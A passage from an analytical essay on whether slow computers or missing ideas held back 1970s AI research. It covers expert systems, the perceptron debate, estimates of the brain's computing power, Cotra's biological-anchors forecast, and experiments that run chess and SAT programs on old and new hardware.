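| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

Getting the same effect by speeding up a blind search would require a machine 43 million times faster. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that somebody might build one by 1995, but chemists could already supply the knowledge in 1965. They argued more generally that a faster machine divides search time by a constant, while knowledge can reduce the exponent, so knowledge matters more as problems grow. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, which they wrote that a large enough speed-up could solve. Their first example was beating all humans at chess.

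The Dendral figures are impressive but slightly overstate the benefit of added knowledge. The drop from a million structures to one came with a new laboratory measurement, NMR data, and not just a better understanding of the old measurements. Still, the two programs are among the best evidence that AI was held back by something other than hardware, because adding knowledge raised their performance from poor to expert on the kind of computers Bostrom considered hopeless.

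Expert systems are also very narrow. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they fail abruptly at the edge of their subject, and imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They attributed this to a lack of common sense, the facts that everyone knows and nobody writes down, such as that water flows downhill and that people live for a single stretch of time. A program that reads English needs such facts to understand almost every sentence. For example, it can't tell from grammar alone that the pen is an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "The ink is in the pen".

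Lenat came to this view through his work on Eurisko, a program designed to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected computer time to be the eventual limit, but he and Feigenbaum reported that the program was limited instead by its lack of knowledge about the everyday world. This is an author's diagnosis of his own program and not a controlled test, but it is somewhat more credible because it contradicted what he had expected.

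In 1984 Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that it would need just under a million "frames", structured entries that each covered one concept, partly by multiplying 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 30 frames per article. As a check, they cited an estimate by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the field, that people store about four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 in total. They expected the work to take 200 person-years of labour over about ten years and to cost $50 million. After that, they expected the program to know enough to learn by reading, and eventually by doing research. Lenat knew the odds were long. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark about having a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works, and his advice to take such a chance.

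If Lenat and Feigenbaum were right, faster computers in 1975 would have made very little difference. MYCIN would have given the same advice sooner, but typing in a million frames, which nobody had started doing, would still have taken two hundred person-years.

Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to enter the knowledge by hand because learning was too slow for a program that knew almost nothing. But the alternative, learning from huge amounts of text or recordings, takes a lot of training compute, meaning the total number of operations used to produce a system by learning. Researchers with 1 MIPS computers could hardly find out how well that would work. The shortage of knowledge may therefore have been partly a shortage of computing power, as Moravec argued from the example of speech recognition. Lenat and Feigenbaum would not have agreed, since they put "If only our neural net were big enough"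 on a list of vain hopes, along with the hope of deducing everything from axioms.

### McCarthy and the missing ideas

McCarthy accepted that programs knew too little, but thought nobody yet had a good way to write the knowledge down. In his review of Lighthill's report, he called this the problem of representation and said most AI researchers expected to need more progress on it before programs could acquire knowledge for themselves.

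His later introduction to the field, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives an example of what makes AI hard. When we hear of a bird, we assume that it can fly, and when we hear that it is a penguin, we take that back. Ordinary mathematical logic cannot do this, because a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. Researchers had to invent new kinds of logic for it, which they began to do in the 1970s. Entering a million facts about birds into a very fast computer would not have solved the problem.

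McCarthy and Lenat disagreed with each other almost as sharply as either did with Moravec. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligence needs only knowledge, not a sophisticated method of reasoning that is still unknown. McCarthy wrote that "a few people" believed human-level AI would come from vast collections of facts written in existing languages, and that most researchers expected to need new fundamental ideas.

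McCarthy went further than this majority view. He wrote that some people think AI needs much faster computers as well as new ideas, but that in his own opinion the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. Someone can accept that ideas were missing and still believe premise 3, because only the claim about speed contradicts it. Programmers can test that claim by running modern methods on old machines.

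On McCarthy's view, the new computers of 1975 would have changed nothing important unless they helped people to have ideas. Moravec was sure they would, but he worked on vision, where he waited hours for a result. McCarthy worked differently. In the Computer History Museum interview, he recalled that he had proposed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, because computers were expensive and a researcher at a terminal spends most of the time "thinking about what the computer has done". A machine a thousand times faster does little for someone who works that way.

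McCarthy did not blame slow computers in his review of Lighthill's report either. He wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," but he acknowledged that the field had real faults. One was the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what anyone can learn from it. Another was that people invented a general scheme for intelligence and published predictions based on it. Faster machines would not have fixed either fault, and might well have made the first one worse.

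McCarthy's own forecasting record shows how hard it is to tell whether programs lack an idea or just speed. Lighthill had been disappointed that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy answered that he had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978. He added that master-level play would take more than improved searching, because programs would also have to recognise patterns on the board and break a position into parts. He lost the bet. Later programs passed master level mainly by searching much faster, without most of what he had thought they needed.

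### Dreyfus and the wrong approach

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that faster computers and better programs would both fail, because the whole approach rested on a mistake about how people think. He came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. He concluded that they had got computers to solve specific problems but had learned nothing about intelligence.

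*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) argued that programs made of explicit rules leave out three things that people do all the time. The first, which Dreyfus called "fringe consciousness", is a vague awareness of a whole situation, like a chess player's sense that one corner of the board matters before looking at it closely. The second is telling what is essential to a problem from what is incidental, and the third is understanding an ambiguous remark without first listing and eliminating its other meanings. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four types and held that two of them did not need these abilities. Significant progress in the other two, he wrote, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only prototype was the human brain.

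Dreyfus and Lenat started from much the same observation, that understanding "The box is in the pen" requires knowing about boxes and pens. Lenat thought the necessary facts could all be typed in, though the list would be long. Dreyfus thought the list was infinite. He also thought the problem was circular, because which facts are relevant depends on the context, but a program can only work out the context from the facts. If Dreyfus was right, Cyc could never be finished. By putting the number of frames at a million, Lenat was betting against both Dreyfus and the hardware explanation.

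Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long and angry rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One of his objections was that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. This is a fair criticism of the strong claim that programs *cannot* do these things, but not of the weaker claim that the methods of the 1960s would not do them, for which Dreyfus had a good deal of evidence.

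Dreyfus's position implies that the laboratories of 1975 would have made progress with their new machines in the two tractable areas but remained stuck in the others. But his argument may give hardware a larger role than he intended. McCarthy observed that people who invented new kinds of machines in the hope that they would be intelligent usually ended up simulating them on ordinary computers, because a computer can simulate any kind of machine. If intelligence needs something organised like a brain, a fast enough digital computer could in principle simulate it, so the computer's speed would matter a great deal.

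### Neural networks after "Perceptrons"

Neural networks already offered a brain-like alternative to writing rules. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of those connections, called weights. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built and promoted one kind, the perceptron, in which a single layer of weights does the learning. Minsky had built a neural network as a young man, but he and Papert proved in their 1969 book "Perceptrons" that such machines cannot do some very simple tasks.

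The simplest case is a unit with two inputs, each on or off, that should fire when exactly one input is on. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so *t* is at least 0. Each input must make the unit fire alone, so both weights are greater than *t*. The two weights together are then more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this, so a faster computer would not help.

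A network with a second layer of units can do the task easily, but no method for training several layers was widely known. When a network with hidden layers gives a wrong answer, the training method has to work out which of its many weights caused the error. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending their work to several layers would be fruitless, and most researchers turned to other approaches, though interest had begun to fade before the book came out. Paul Werbos described a suitable training method, backpropagation, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone in AI noticed. It became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

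A rough calculation suggests that backpropagation would have been hard to use in the 1970s, even though its absence looks like a clear case of a missing idea. Training by backpropagation takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example. A network of 100,000 weights, about as large as would fit comfortably in the memory of a 1975 computer, needs 600,000 operations per example. A million examples would take 6 × 10^11 operations, or about a week on a machine that does a million a second. Learning methods take a lot of trial and error, and fifty such runs would have kept the whole machine busy for nearly a year. A computer a thousand times faster could do all fifty overnight.

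Faster computers in 1975 might have made a large difference in this case, though not immediately, because someone would still have had to find or rediscover the training method and collect a million examples. Both the hardware and the method were missing, and the lack of each made it harder to see the value of the other.

### Money and promises

AI funding suffered several shocks. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and American support for it largely ended. Lighthill called machine translation the field's most notorious disappointment, with enormous sums spent for very little useful result. His own report caused a loss of confidence in Britain that lasted almost a decade, and the next attempt at a major British programme began only in September 1982. In the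 United States, military funding fell after the Vietnam War. Skinner (2012) recounts in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* that George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, had to mediate between generals who wanted applications and researchers who wanted to follow their curiosity.

Cuts of this kind can slow a field down, but they do not explain the disappointments that came before them or the absence of human-level AI. Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, estimated in his reply to Lighthill that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. American researchers kept most of that advantage through the 1970s and got no visibly closer to general intelligence. Funding greatly affected what individual laboratories could do, but a twentyfold difference in it did not determine whether the field succeeded.

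The British dispute was also partly about hardware. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, and both Michie and Sutherland argued that British researchers would get nowhere without one. Michie explained that they needed it mainly to run American AI software, which was written for the PDP-10, rather than for its speed or design, so the hardware problem was not the one Moravec's account would suggest. Sutherland added that Britain had too few first-class AI researchers to make good use of a sum like a million pounds. He preferred to send young people to Minsky's laboratory and wait for them to come back.

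Inflated claims made all of this worse. In 1972 respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his colleagues' habits in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He argued that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody still believed that it understood. He made the same complaint about the name "General Problem Solver", which Newell and Simon had given to a program that solved puzzles.

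Some of the field's defenders see the stagnation as largely a matter of expectations. Sutherland thought it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what took evolution a million years. Skinner finds it curious that people lost faith in AI during what she considers an immensely fruitful period. If they are right, faster computers would have brought better demonstrations in 1975, and perhaps more money, but also bolder promises and another disappointment a few years later. Faster computers would also have made machine translation cheaper, but no more accurate.

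### Which explanations compete with the hardware argument

A rival explanation may conflict with premise 3 (that nobody could have built human-level AI on the machines of the time) or only with premise 4 (which implies that better machines would have changed the outcome).

| Explanation | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial explosion | compatible | conflicts: the explosion cancels the gain |
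| Too little knowledge | compatible | conflicts, unless faster machines can also learn the knowledge |
| New ideas needed | compatible | conflicts, unless faster machines help people to find them |
| Old computers fast enough (McCarthy) | conflicts | conflicts |
| Rules are the wrong approach (Dreyfus) | compatible | conflicts, as long as researchers keep to rules |
| No method for training several layers | compatible | partly compatible: both were missing |
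| Funding cuts and inflated claims | compatible | compatible: they may explain the weak machines |

The weak conclusion needs only premise 3, and only McCarthy's opinion about old computers contradicts that premise. Someone can accept Lighthill's, Lenat's or Dreyfus's account of what was wrong with AI in 1975 and still agree that researchers with 1 MIPS computers should have been expected to fail to produce a human-level machine. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence for any of the three accounts, since it would have happened even if all three were wrong.

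Their case has to rest on smaller episodes in which one factor changed and the others stayed roughly the same. Of these, Dendral and PUFF are the best evidence for the importance of knowledge, and chess is the best evidence for the importance of speed. The episodes support different explanations because the tasks differ. A chemist could tell Feigenbaum's group the rules for reading a spectrum, so a slow computer was enough. Moravec needed a faster one to discover possible rules for seeing a chair, because nobody could tell him what they were.

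## What human-equivalent hardware means

Moravec's estimate of the whole brain's computing power also came from his work on robot vision. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because computer programs could already do the same job. This let him work out how fast a computer must be to match the retina, then scale up to the whole brain.

A human retina has about 100 million neurons, and about a million nerve fibres run from it to the rest of the brain. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there, and the whole retina handles about ten images a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

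- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 10^8 instructions per image
- 10^8 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 ops, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 10^9 ops × 100,000 = 10^14 ops for the brain, which has about 100,000 times the retina's volume

Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. If the estimate is right, Kasparov was using his brain for chess at about one-thirtieth efficiency, which Moravec thought plausible. This is a weak check, because nobody knows what the fraction should be, and one three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

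Bostrom took 10^14 as his low estimate and got his high one by counting signals. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and he multiplied as follows:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He treated each bit as one operation, which gave 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

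In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg arrived at a figure between these two. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seem to form columns of about 100 that work as units, so he estimated that the 3 × 10^10 cortical neurons form about 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 nerve pulses a second and each pulse takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 ops. But he had rounded the number of columns down from 3 × 10^8. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so his method gives about 9 × 10^16 ops without the rounding.

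### Later estimates

The most thorough estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities, and found figures from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He gave less weight to scaling up from one part of the brain, as Moravec had done.

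Carlsmith also considered a limit from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain uses only about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

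Carlsmith's work also explains much of the gap between Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates. Bostrom assumed that a synapse passes a signal 100 times a second, but Carlsmith estimates an average of only about 0.1 to 2 times. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's multiplication gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 ops, much closer to Moravec's result than to Bostrom's original one.

Researchers have not narrowed the range much since then. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure but raises it to about 3 × 10^16 for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that engineers will probably not match the brain's efficiency. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a convenient unit and doesn't claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

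*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second. It assumes that 86 billion neurons each fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and do 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time. That firing rate is the maximum, because a neuron must pause after each pulse. Real neurons fire far less often, so the range is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate of what a working brain does.

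| Source | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | Modelling the brain's mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 (10^15 probably enough) |
| Sandberg | Links between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Counting events at synapses | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | Bits passing through synapses | 10^17 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Every neuron firing at its maximum rate | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 |

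### What the estimates leave uncertain

Sandberg doubted that the retina is a good sample of the brain. The retina is flat, very regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same volume. He also objected to scaling by volume, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be too small, but scaling by neurons would lower it to between 10^12 and 10^13 ops.

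Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another part of the brain if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. He defended using volume, arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same energy and materials. He thought evolution may have packed computation more densely into the retina than into the rest of the brain, because vision is so important, or less densely, because the retina has to be thin enough to see through. He also rejected Sandberg's method of counting pulses because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

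The largest uncertainty is how much of a neuron's detail a program has to copy. Bostrom assumed that simple standard parts could stand in for neurons. His 2005 postscript contrasted this with the Blue Brain project, which set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in electrical and chemical detail on a computer doing 2.28 × 10^13 operations a second. He estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Using his own count of 10^11 neurons, the figure would be ten times higher. In 2008 he and Sandberg published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives their computing requirements as 10^15 to 10^30, depending on the detail included.

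Matching what people can do should take less computing power than copying somebody's brain, but neuroscientists can't yet say how much less. Carlsmith gave the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. He also described an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip. Although they could observe and change everything in it, they did not get a meaningful account of how it processes information.

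The estimate of 10^14 instructions per second assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. It comes to about 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, which Moravec admitted is probably not enough to simulate a neuron. Bostrom pointed out that researchers might learn to write these efficient programs only by studying a working simulation of a whole brain, in which case the programs would come after human-level AI. So 10^14 may be enough for researchers who understand the brain very well, but those who can only copy it neuron by neuron may need 10^17 or more.

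Operations per second also leave out memory and communication, though Moravec and Bostrom did consider memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses and got 10^14 bytes, which fits the usual ratio of one byte per operation per second. Bostrom concluded that speed would be harder to achieve than memory. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory ten times higher, at 10^15 bytes. Carlsmith's impression was that speed is often not what limits AI programs and brain models. Eugene Izhikevich built a large brain simulation but lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Moravec had run into the communication problem on the Connection Machine.

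### Running compute and training compute

All these figures are for running compute, the computing power needed to run a finished AI system. If the system is produced by learning, researchers also need training compute, and the two amounts can differ greatly. Carlsmith cited the program ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more.

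The original hardware argument doesn't make this distinction. Bostrom expected machines to learn "in the same way a child does", by interacting with adults and objects. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child could do so on the computer it ran on, though it would take as long as a childhood. Moravec came closer to the distinction when he noticed that a program has to learn only once, since its owner can then copy it. He imagined training programs on factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own, but he did not estimate the total computation needed to train a human-level system.

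Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, did so in a long draft report. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know when "transformative AI" (TAI) would become affordable, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her simplest estimate uses a human life. She took about a billion seconds, or 32 years, as the time from birth to peak productivity, and Carlsmith's figure for the brain:

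10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The next table shows how long some computers would take to do that much work running continuously at the stated speed. Fugaku was a Japanese supercomputer, and the V100 is an Nvidia chip that many AI researchers used.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI computer, 1970s and 1980s | 10^6 | 32 billion years |
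| One V100 | 10^14 | 320 years |
| Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 120 years |
| Fugaku, 2020 | 4 × 10^17 | 29 days |

Blue Gene/L was faster than the brain by Moravec's estimate, but simulating one human upbringing on it would take more than a century.

Cotra thought 10^24 was too low because existing AI systems learned from far more data than any person sees, and human babies start with abilities that evolution gave them. Engineers also tend to fall further behind nature in the resources needed to make a thing than in those needed to run it. She therefore raised the estimate about a thousandfold, to 10^27. She then moved her middle estimate to about 10^28, reasoning that if a small amount of computing were enough, some rich company would already have succeeded.

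At the other extreme, researchers might have to repeat the search that produced the brain in the first place. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, doing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they did 10^25 FLOP per second:

10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

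Fugaku would need about eight million billion years for this. The total is very rough, and it excludes the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt checked the total against the energy available to animals and got upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, which is close agreement for such a rough estimate.

Cotra gave little weight to either extreme, with 5% on the lifetime figure and 10% on the evolution figure, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report. Most of the rest, 65%, went to estimates for a large neural network trained by the methods of 2020. Each estimate is the compute needed to run the network, multiplied by the length of each example it learns from and by the number of examples. An example might last a few seconds, if trainers can tell almost at once whether the network did well, or years, if they have to wait for the results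 of a long project. Her middle estimates were about 10^31 FLOP for short examples, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^38 for long ones. She combined the weighted estimates with forecasts of computer prices, spending and better methods, and got an even chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) made his case through an imaginary conversation with a series of forecasters. The first is Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach that speed.

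Yudkowsky's main argument compares computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AI turns operations into intelligence. He thought the people who had counted the operations of evolution, and then Cotra, had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity.

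He wrote that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two. Knowledge rarely disappears, so the computing power needed should fall over time, and estimates of it based on today's methods will tend to be too high.

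Yudkowsky was also confident that a human-level mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A fast chip can do the work of many slow processors by taking their tasks in turn. The reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of one step before the next can start. A chip should therefore need far fewer operations than a brain for some jobs. This puts Yudkowsky closer to McCarthy than to Bostrom on premise 1, though he didn't go as far as McCarthy. He thought the brain's software was less than 1% efficient. Cutting Carlsmith's 10^15 to 1% leaves 10^13, which is still ten million times more than AI researchers had in the 1970s.

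Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. In *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*, he defended a more modest use of the figures. Training one enormous network is a crude way to build AI, and a cleverer method would only make AI arrive sooner, so the date at which the crude method becomes affordable can serve as a rough latest date. The comparison with 20 watts is a much weaker objection to this use, although the latest date depends on the assumption that the crude method would work.

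Cotra had also allowed for growing knowledge, by assuming that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years. That rate turned out to be her biggest error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reported that better methods had made training about three times more efficient each year, compared with about 1.3 times in her forecast. Over six years, her rate compounds to a factor of about 5 and the actual one to about 730. With corrected growth rates, a later version of her model gives AGI in 2030.

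Alexander considered this mostly a success for Cotra's approach. Progress had been smooth enough to measure, and the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky had expected to make her units meaningless had not appeared. He also credited Yudkowsky for rightly saying that 2050 was too late. The error damages biological forecasting more than Alexander allowed, because it was in the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody knew how to graph. A factor of 730 in six years means the training compute needed for a given result depends heavily on the year, so a fixed number from biology can't determine it.

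### When computers passed each threshold

The same figures are on firmer ground as dates for the hardware itself.

| Threshold | Fastest supercomputer | Affordable chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops (Moravec, and Bostrom's low estimate) | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | One Nvidia V100, released in 2017, about $10,000 in 2020 |
| 10^15 ops (Carlsmith) | Roadrunner, 2008 | One Nvidia H100, released in 2022 |
| 10^17 ops (Bostrom's high estimate) | Summit, 2018 | About 1,000 V100s, or $10 million, in 2020 |

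The two columns are not quite comparable. Supercomputers are usually rated on high-precision arithmetic, while the figures for the chips are for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. The chips are more than ten times slower at high-precision work. The table also leaves out memory. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of the 10^14 bytes that Moravec thought the brain holds, so a single chip passed his threshold for speed but fell far short of the one for memory.

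Bostrom's forecast for the high estimate was as good as his forecast for the low one, since 2018 falls well within his range of 2015 to 2024. But AI researchers could not use the world's fastest computers when they first appeared, as Moravec had predicted in 1998. He saw no reason to use a rare $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Judged on speed alone, the V100 was ten times too expensive in 2020.

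Developers crossed the lifetime threshold for training at about the same time. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is more computation than a human brain does in 32 years on Carlsmith's estimate. The evolution figure is about 40 million billion times larger than PaLM's.

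### What premises 1 and 5 can mean

The later estimates do not show that 10^14 ops is a minimum either. Carlsmith said explicitly that his methods show only what would probably be enough, given the right program. Premise 1, as a claim about what is necessary, has only indirect support, mainly that nobody had found a way to do what the brain does with far less.

Premise 3, the claim that nobody could have succeeded in the 1970s, still holds fairly well because the gap was so large. It is stronger for any system that has to learn most of what it knows, because training also takes computation. At 10^6 ops, one human lifetime of computation would have taken more than twice the age of the universe, and ten thousand such computers together would still have taken three million years. Only a program that people wrote largely by hand, as McCarthy and Lenat hoped to do, could have avoided that much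 computation.

When premise 5, that human-equivalent hardware is coming, comes true depends on what "human-equivalent hardware" means. If it means a computer somewhere in the world that could run a human-level program, the premise came true between 2005 and 2018. If it means a machine that an ordinary AI laboratory could buy, it came true around 2017 for the low estimate and a few years later for the middle one. If it means enough computing power to train a system for a human lifetime, it came true around 2022. If researchers have to repeat evolution, current hardware is far from sufficient.

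The choice affects how we judge the years after Blue Gene/L. Someone who counts from 2005 has to treat the lack of human-level AI in 2015 as evidence about software, while someone who counts training compute can still blame the hardware. Both readings are reasonable, but switching from one to the other after each disappointment is not, because anyone who can fall back on a requirement of 10^41 FLOP could blame hardware for almost any failure.

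## New methods on old computers, and old methods on new ones

Computers and methods have improved together since the 1970s, so the history of the field alone can't show whether slow computers or inadequate methods held AI back. But a program does the same calculations on any computer, so experimenters can change one factor while keeping the other fixed, by running a recent program at the speed of an old computer or an old program on a recent one.

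If a modern program does well at the speed of a PDP-10, the old hardware was good enough for that task. If the task were anything close to general intelligence, premise 3 (that nobody could have succeeded on those machines) would be false. If an old program gets much better on a modern computer, its designers mainly lacked speed, which would support premise 4. Neither result would show whether anyone in 1975 could have thought of the modern program, but these experiments are the closest thing to a controlled test of the argument.

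A **hardware overhang** exists when computers could already run a capable system but nobody has the software yet. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, which would mean they had an enormous overhang. Premise 3 is that they had none for human-level AI.

### Chess at the speed of a 1994 PC

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, looked for an overhang in chess using Stockfish 8, a strong free program. To simulate older computers, Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine. Hippke then had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and against older programs, and used published speed tests to convert the results into MIPS and then into years.

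At the full speed of a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. (A lead of 200 points means the stronger player scores about three points out of four.) Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A desktop PC with a 486 chip reached that speed in 1994, so with the right program, a home computer could have played Kasparov on equal terms three years before Deep Blue's victory.

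Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much as Stockfish needs on a PC of the mid-1990s. Stockfish searches far fewer positions on such a PC, about 6,000 a second compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. McCarthy had expected a saving of this kind.

Hippke compares Stockfish with the best PC programs of each period rather than with a supercomputer, and so gets a much smaller overhang of two to three orders of magnitude, or about ten years. The overhang also shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can examine many positions. By a rough calculation, little of it would be left on a PDP-10. At 1 MIPS and 16,000 instructions per position, a program examines about 11,000 positions in three minutes. Houdini 3, a leading program of the early 2010s, drops from a rating of about 3,200 to about 2,000 when limited to that many positions per move, which makes it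 as good as a strong club player but far weaker than Kasparov.

Stockfish's strength on a slow computer also comes partly from fast ones, because its developers test new versions by playing a huge number of games against old versions. A programmer with a 486 in 1994 could have run Stockfish, but would have had great trouble developing it.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the reverse test. He first tried Rebel 6.0, a 1990s program, on a modern computer, but it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the difference could not be measured. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one. Good home computers had become only about eight times faster in those years, which closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the rating list. Better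 software accounts for the rest. Hippke tested only fast games.

### What happens when both change

Chess programs are a special case, but a similar experiment has been done with logic problems. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a program has to find out whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. This is the kind of pure search problem Lighthill had in mind when he wrote about the combinatorial explosion, since every extra variable doubles the number of possible choices.

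In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three old programs and three new ones on 200 such problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. They ran each program on both a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019, which covered all four combinations of old and new programs and computers.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | Programs of 1996–2003 | Programs of 2016–2019 |
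|---|---|---|
| Computer of 1999 | 37 to 73 | 77 to 106 |
| Computer of 2019 | 71 to 93 | 188 to 195 |

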